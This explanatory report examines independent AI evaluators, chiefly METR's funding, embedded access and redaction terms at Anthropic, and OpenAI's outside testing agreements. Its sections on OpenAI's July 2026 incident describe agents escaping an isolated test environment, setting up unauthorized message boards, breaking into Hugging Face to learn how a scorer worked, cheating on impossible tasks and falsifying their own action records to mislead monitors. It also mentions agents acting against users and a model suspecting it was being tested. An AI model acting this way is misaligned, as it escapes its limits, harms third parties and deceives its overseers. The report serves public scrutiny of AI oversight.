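METR does accept free tokens and model access from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Tokens, the units in which companies charge for a model's use, are worth money, but access matters more. If a company stopped giving METR tokens, it could buy them with donations, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model. However it is funded, METR needs permission to evaluate closed models. Of the 22 evaluations and reviews of companies' work that METR lists, only three had no company involvement, and all three concerned Chinese models, from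 DeepSeek and Qwen, that anyone can download.

METR also makes concessions to get that permission. It assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement, but according to Tom's Guide, Anthropic still had an opportunity to review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

Donations tie an evaluator's funding to its findings less closely than fees do. A developer that dislikes a report can end the contract, whereas a donor usually has no stake in any one report. But donors still have preferences, and the evaluator may guess them without being told. Someone who funds research on AI catastrophes probably believes they are likely, and may be disappointed by a series of reassuring results. A donor who owns shares in an AI company could prefer reassuring results.

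Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses company money, but that does not address this criticism, which is about friendships, careers and shared beliefs. People who know how to test frontier models often learned by building them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI.

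Koivula and Tlaie describe how such careers can affect judgment. An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own shares she can't yet sell. Another may hope for a job at a company he is assessing, much as some regulators later join the firms they supervised. They add that studies of financial auditing have found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. Embedding probably makes the problem worse, since evaluators from both Faculty and METR will spend their working days beside people who could hire them.

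An evaluator that refused to hire anyone from a developer would lose many of the people best able to notice a misleading answer. It makes more sense to require staff to sell or disclose any shares they hold in developers, and to wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed.

Like Sacks, the essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* criticizes METR as too close to AI companies, but it does so from the opposite political direction. It places METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute in one social cluster of people worried about extinction, and argues that their evaluations have ended up helping the companies. Neither criticism shows that METR changed a finding, and METR's critical review of May 2026 is evidence against that. Shared assumptions are harder to rule out, because people who agree about which dangers matter may all neglect the same one.

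### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has run an experiment on how AI evaluators are affected by who pays them. The closest good evidence comes from a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose its own auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client.

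The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made several changes together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so that the plant could not pick a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
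- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors often reported figures just below the limit, which suggests that they knew which result the plant needed.

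Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the reduction. Auditors who worked in both groups also reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the change did not depend on finding more honest people.

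This is strong evidence that an auditor's terms of work can shape the findings, but weaker evidence about the effect of who pays, because the researchers also changed how auditors were chosen, how much they were paid and how their work was checked. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no back-checks might have invented the numbers without making a visit. If a government fund paid Accenture's fee but Anthropic still chose the evaluator and nobody repeated the tests, the arrangement would copy only one part of the Gujarat reform.

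Several features of the experiment do not carry over to AI. Most importantly, an engineer can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, while AI evaluators have no agreed limit and often no reliable instrument. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. A second evaluator can rerun a hacking test and compare scores, but if two evaluators disagree about whether a model has hidden goals, no measurement will show which of them was honest.

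Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign at random, while there are only a few frontier developers and a few organisations able to examine them. Choosing at random between three evaluators would still stop a developer from picking the friendliest, but the one chosen might lack the skills for the job.

The plants in Gujarat also had to submit to audits, and the state regulator could punish them for what the auditors found, which is probably why honest reports led to cleaner air. Anthropic invited Accenture in and can decide for itself what to do about the findings, so even perfectly truthful evaluators might bring about less change than the auditors in Gujarat did.

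The bias would probably take a different form too. Many of the auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers to a government office. Faculty has little reason to invent test results, because a well-known consultancy that did so would risk its reputation with thousands of clients. It has more discretion over which tests to run, how long to pursue a strange result, and whether to call a weakness "significant" or "minor". A back-check that only repeated Faculty's chosen tests would not detect bias in any of these decisions.

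Anthropic could still try something close to a back-check without waiting for a law. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic expects developers to work with several evaluators at once. Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's staff could examine the same model as Faculty's, choose their own tests, and publish before seeing Faculty's results. METR is funded by donations and Faculty by Anthropic's fees, so if METR kept finding problems that Faculty had missed, outsiders would have a reason to suspect that the fees had affected Faculty's evaluations.

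## METR working inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that the six-member METR team had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. For most of its earlier reviews, METR had read documents that Anthropic chose to send and asked questions about them. With direct access, the team can also look for documents that Anthropic didn't think to send.

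Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the six METR researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. This may help the researchers more than their access to Anthropic's systems does. People often don't write up failed experiments, so an evaluator is more likely to hear about one from the person who ran it than to find a record of it.

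METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. Excluding customer data is easy to defend, but the other two exclusions could hide something important. If a company's lawyers take charge of investigating a serious incident, their findings may be privileged. Architecture matters because much of Anthropic's case for low risk has rested on models having to write out complicated plans in a chain of thought, and some designs could let a model do more of its reasoning without writing anything down. METR would probably have to rely on Anthropic to find out whether a new model had such a design.

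Anthropic gave its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to account publicly for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this material and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. It wants these evaluators to be experts in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, but it needs Anthropic's permission to do its work, so its operational independence is limited.

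### Three tiers of access

METR works under the most generous of three sets of terms that Anthropic is developing.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
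| Third | Access close to an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Starting small is reasonable because an evaluator in this field may handle details that would help someone build a weapon. But SecureBio also knows that Anthropic will read its review before deciding whether to expand its access and publication rights.

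Anthropic said that all its evaluator partnerships except METR's are at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. So Accenture, which Anthropic pays, starts with weaker rights to publish than METR, which is unpaid. This partly settles a question that the Accenture agreement left open. A bank that hears Accenture has evaluators inside Anthropic may not realise that they have weaker publication rights than METR.

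### The bargaining over publication

These terms followed a dispute over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this because they worried that findings could leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open by the time of the announcement two days later.

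On 14 October, between the two reports, METR published conditions for this kind of work. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication of its assessments, and openness about any redactions and limits on access. Each condition guards against a way a company could weaken an evaluation without forbidding it. Employees are less likely to admit a problem while a manager listens. A company that can't veto a report can still review it for so long that the model is out of date by publication. And if an evaluator can't mention a redaction, readers may assume they are seeing all the evidence.

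Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, though it had held one over the earlier review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR promised that its report would openly describe "the scope, access, and other limitations" of the work.

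It is hard to tell how narrow the redactions will be. UA.News lists customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture as the categories Anthropic may remove, but Reuters reports that METR cannot see these in the first place. If both accounts are right, Anthropic could remove only what METR had come across by accident, and METR could publish almost everything it learned through its normal work. That would be a surprising concession, since Anthropic had just been bargaining for control.

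The underlying disagreement is hard to settle with better wording. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, if a developer discovered a way to train models twice as efficiently, competitors would want to know how. The discovery would also be evidence that dangerous abilities may arrive sooner than anyone had planned for, and an evaluator could hardly explain that evidence without revealing part of the method.

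Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that competitors ought to learn more from each other. AI companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information in private, so their researchers read one another's public reports to learn how other companies monitor or align their models. She thinks those reports rarely contain enough detail to be as useful as they could be. This is a good argument for publishing safety methods, but a weaker one for publishing evidence about what makes research faster, because competitors could use that evidence to speed up their own.

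Companies also fear that attackers will steal their information from the evaluator, and METR's two security incidents in 2026 show that the threat is real. METR judged that the attackers reached nothing sensitive, which counts in its favour. But both incidents happened before Anthropic gave METR staff employee-level access, which probably makes METR a more attractive target now.

But removing paragraphs from a report does not prevent theft, so the incidents are poor evidence for giving a company control over what evaluators write. They do support strict rules about where evaluators keep confidential material, and Anthropic's decision to issue its own hardware may help with that. A disadvantage is that METR's staff may be drafting criticism of Anthropic on laptops that Anthropic manages.

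### The assessment of 5 November

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat that this work began well before the new arrangement and was separate from that of the embedded evaluators. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, a much wider right than the one it described in October. The assessment shows what METR can learn with deep access, but it does not test the new terms for publication.

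The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. The internal data covered test scores of unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents.

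In a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share with METR, and the interviews excluded some topics, according to METR passages quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. It believed they knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration.

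METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

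The result depends partly on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR included three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, which lacked the newest data, had reported a speedup of 1.7. thezvi points out that with only the released models, someone could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace.

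The estimate also depends on the method. With other reasonable choices, METR got figures from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

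METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, a company working at twice its old pace would drop to about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting human researchers, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

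Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures for their own work. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup is not the company's. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish. Giving the polls little weight was consistent with METR's criticism of Anthropic in May for basing a conclusion on a staff survey.

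The future pace of progress matters more for safety than the current pace. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

### What a reader can check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold what "could accelerate other AI developers". It let METR freely publish its highest-level conclusions. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, the table and the notes elsewhere in the report cover every redaction important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what had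 been removed.

Readers can check some of these claims more easily than others. The growth in test scores is the easiest to check, because METR published its estimate, the interval and the results of other methods, and outsiders can run their own tests on the released models, though not on Models 2, 3 and 4. The claim about training compute rests on company records that METR saw but the public cannot inspect. Readers have only METR's guess at the share of the speedup due to AI, which METR warns is uncertain. The bottlenecks would show whether progress is about to speed up again, but readers can check almost nothing about them because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted that analysis.

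METR's access let the public learn something about Anthropic's own statements. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR had read. There Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. A reviewer who had seen only the public version could not have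 noticed these omissions.

### Whether disclosing a redaction preserves trust

Without METR's disclosure, readers would naturally have assumed that its conclusions rested mainly on the published chart of test scores. They now know that the most informative evidence is missing, but not whether it would make them more worried or less. thezvi thinks METR is implying that the hidden case for rapid acceleration is stronger than the public one. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. A sceptic could therefore just as easily guess that the hidden evidence is weak.

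Six weeks earlier, Cotra had written that other scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator like METR isn't lying, but ideally should not have to trust its judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a competent investigation from a careless or overly friendly one. METR admitted that its November assessment made the public rely on its judgment more than was ideal. METR is probably honest, since it volunteered this about its own report, but readers still can't judge how well it weighed the evidence.

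Anthropic also had little reason to suppress this particular conclusion, because Amodei had been giving much the same warning since September. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a doubling of its pace might attract investors as well as alarm regulators. Disclosed redactions would be harder to accept in a dispute, for example if METR concluded that a safeguard had failed, Anthropic disagreed, and the evidence had been redacted.

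Letting someone else read the whole report would reduce the problem. thezvi accepts the redactions because there would otherwise be no report, but wants Congress to see the full version and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A small group of outside scientists, bound to secrecy, could also check whether METR interpreted the evidence reasonably. The public would still have to trust somebody, but a mistake by METR would be more likely to be discovered.

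### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, a rotating staff and procedures developed over decades, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He prefers the arrangement to having none, but expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also designing their own tests.

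The November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about 27 weeks of work for one person, to answer a single question with a great deal of help from Anthropic. At that rate, six people who did nothing else could answer perhaps ten such questions a year. That is far too few to check everything a frontier developer does, but it might be enough to make Anthropic's staff more careful, provided that METR chooses the questions and nobody knows in advance where it will look. Krell's own test is whether Anthropic adds more embedded evaluators as its models become more capable.

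Rotation is meant to prevent capture, in which an examiner comes to see a company as its managers do. METR's staff are at risk of this because they share offices with the people they assess and depend on them for explanations. According to thezvi, the METR team began the assessment not expecting a substantial acceleration and ended up close to the view that people inside Anthropic already held. The obvious explanation is that good evidence changed their minds, but eleven weeks of discussion with Anthropic's researchers may instead have taught them to read ambiguous evidence as those researchers did. An outsider would need the redacted evidence to tell which explanation is right.

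Some evidence so far suggests that METR has not been captured. In its companion review, published the same day, METR wrote that Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, which a captured examiner would be unlikely to write. But the embedded team had only just started, and capture through familiarity would take time to develop.

Replacing the six every year or two would limit that familiarity, but it would have serious drawbacks. Few people have the skills to replace them, and METR's view of the bottlenecks kept changing as it received more detail, so newcomers could easily spend their first months being wrong. METR could keep some experienced members while it replaced others, and staff who have never worked at Anthropic could review the team's drafts. With either measure, Anthropic would still have chosen METR, whereas the Gujarat reforms took the choice of auditor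 away from the factories.

METR differs most from bank examiners in how much power it has. A bank cannot refuse examiners or make them leave, and the regulator that employs them can order the bank to change its practices. Bank examiners can keep most of their findings secret because the regulator can act on them. METR has no such authority behind it and has to rely on publication, so a redaction limits it more than it would limit a bank regulator.

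After the November assessment, thezvi quoted Cotra's view that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If she is right, the policy's rules for crossing that threshold now apply. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, covering where it stood under the policy and what new safety measures it would take. METR can publicly disagree with that analysis, but Anthropic will decide whether it has crossed the threshold.

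## OpenAI's outside investigators and assessors

OpenAI set out its terms for outside testers in November 2025, ten months before Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract excerpts, so readers can compare OpenAI's description of the terms with what testers had to sign.

Some of this work is open-ended, with outside groups applying their own methods to a model before release. Before GPT-5 came out, such groups tested how well it could work alone, deceive people, plan laboratory work and hack. OpenAI gave some of them versions of the model with fewer safeguards and let several read its chain of thought.

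At other times OpenAI asks outsiders to review its own methods. It trained a version of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outsiders to criticize the experiment because few of them have the equipment to repeat it. It changed the procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions. OpenAI also asks specialists to try a model in their own field. For GPT-5, a panel worked through biological scenarios with a version that refused nothing, and scored how much it would help a novice.

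OpenAI offers to compensate every assessor with money or free use of its models, and says that the compensation never depends on the result. Some assessors, including METR, decline the money.

The contracts give OpenAI more control over publication than its description suggests. OpenAI wrote that it reviews outsiders' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. But the contract excerpts require its written approval before any publication and do not limit its reasons for refusing. They also treat anything a tester discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. If a tester found that a prototype deceived its users, and OpenAI never released the prototype, the tester would need permission to publish the finding. In one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

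In May 2026 OpenAI followed this with advice on method in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, asking evaluators to state whether a test is meant to show what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds, or how two models compare. The result can depend heavily on how long the model may try and on the harness, the software that gives a model tools and keeps track of its work. In one hacking test, the UK AI Security Institute improved performance by up to 59% by raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at that limit, so a low score may mean only that the tester stopped early.

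Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. When its reviewers discounted successes achieved by cheating, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Good behaviour can also mislead. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform deliberately. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning appeared to treat the task as a possible test.

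This is good advice, and readers can apply it to OpenAI's own results. But it covers only the quality of a test, not who picks the tester or who may publish. In a footnote, OpenAI also left open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, six weeks before its agents broke into another company.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

During OpenAI's internal hacking tests in July 2026, agents escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. OpenAI (2026) promised a review with outside advisers, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee.

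On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. Its spring assessment of four companies had documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish what the agents had done, how their reasoning had developed, whether they had deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wanted them to find the causes, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

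Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour to answer these questions. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The next day, METR and OpenAI agreed on a much narrower investigation.

OpenAI did most of the investigation itself. Its staff examined how the agents had got past its security, what in their training had encouraged this, why its safeguards had failed and what to change. According to OpenAI's technical report, CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the main findings. METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour.

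Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they were allowed to answer. Six resembled questions from METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was worth asking because the test's builders estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. It was also the most likely of the seven to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI's models.

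The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have gone further. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done but not judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

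The question of whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern came up again in November, when California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". This is the plaintiff's allegation, and METR's investigators had no opportunity to look into it.

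### Six days at OpenAI

The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They worked from transcripts, the records of each agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could make the agents look more single-minded than they were, because it might miss agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack.

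When the investigators raised questions and noted gaps in their drafts, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, in mid-August, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. They were able to check that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

They spent six days on site in all and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models.

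The biggest gap between METR's proposal and the inquiry was that the investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it meant nobody from METR could put the model in similar situations and see what it would do.

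The investigators also had far too much to read, with many transcripts running to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. They noticed no lies from the model but were not confident they would have caught one.

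Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites this dependence on AI as a reason to consider the study incomplete. The investigators had made much the same point. They could not have covered the material in six days without AI, but with more time, people could have read more of it.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, and they stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, which might have helped readers think about the causes.

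The investigators admitted that they did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* praised the work but said it was not truly independent, because METR's access to future incidents and its free tokens depend on OpenAI's goodwill. The admission supports this criticism. Still, the investigators pressed OpenAI for better data, got it, and substantially revised their findings.

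### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI and the outside investigators published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI summarized its findings in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The two accounts agree on the main facts. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to communicate. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly, and most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. This agreement is weaker corroboration than it may seem, because both reports relied on records that OpenAI had collected, and OpenAI's report drew partly on the outside investigation. METR and Redwood did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no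 mandate to check its claims.

The accounts emphasize different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI named the agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary cause of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but thought the scorer would reject them. OpenAI also acknowledges this reasoning later in its post. The emphasis affects which remedy to choose, since protecting the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have them.

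A larger difference is that OpenAI's blog post does not discuss agents falsifying the records of their own actions. The outside investigators found that agents had studied how to do this, and that about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful falsifications. The omission matters because false records can mislead a monitor that reads them.

OpenAI's account covers a longer period than the outside inquiry, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and drew nearly all of its transcripts from 7 July or later. OpenAI's timeline runs from 12 May to 19 July. In it, OpenAI admits that an internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but that the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. OpenAI volunteered this, which counts in its favour, but no outside investigator could ask why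 the warning had not reached those leaders.

OpenAI also wrote that its current monitors, had they been running, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. METR and Redwood could not test this claim in their inquiry. In a separate exercise between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code and documents, and that OpenAI had them accompanied on site. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities they found that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers did not verify this.

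The terms of that exercise were worse for the public. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, although they had been able to do so in the Hugging Face report.

### Altman's pledge and three dismissals

On 12 September, the day Amodei published his essay, Altman pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Critics quoted that phrase back to the company in November.

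About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed OpenAI had really fired him for repeatedly warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

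Balesni similarly wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, and he denied doing so. All three signed a letter urging OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between them and its staff.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had also uncovered "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three researchers had described in their letter. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalizing contracts with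 outside assessors. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that three safety researchers OpenAI fired had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. He wrote that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and he attributed this to OpenAI's track record.

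The public evidence does not settle the dispute, and both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain internal records to METR could easily tell it something the company considers off limits, especially if nobody has made the limits clear. OpenAI has not disclosed what he said, so outsiders cannot judge whether it would justify dismissal.

The dismissals matter to evaluators even if OpenAI was right. During the Hugging Face inquiry, several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorized message boards since at least May. Another said OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why so many followed one another's requests. Both remarks suggested causes that the seven agreed questions didn't cover. Evaluators who see only the files they request may not learn that there is more to ask about.

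An employee who knows that colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with evaluators, but does not know which rule they broke, has good reason to say as little as possible. CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. The fear is plausible, though Balesni is not a neutral witness. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor, which it could do without discussing anyone's case.

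### The agreements of 16 November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations. It linked them to the commitments it had made under the White House accord and, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's pledge. His quotations from the announcements give these terms:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Staff and duration | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
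| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers one run; a separate review of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

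Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. It will have training data, records of changes to the training, and checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training.

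METR will also receive checkpoints, along with records from OpenAI's monitors, and can set its own priorities within the selected run. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, had strengthened some of the cheating that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Apollo and METR can therefore investigate how such behaviour arises in training, which the summer inquiry had to leave out.

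OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The largest run is an obvious place to start, and OpenAI could hardly be accused of picking an easy case. But the research model behind the Hugging Face attack was only comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a review of the largest run alone could miss similar problems in smaller ones.

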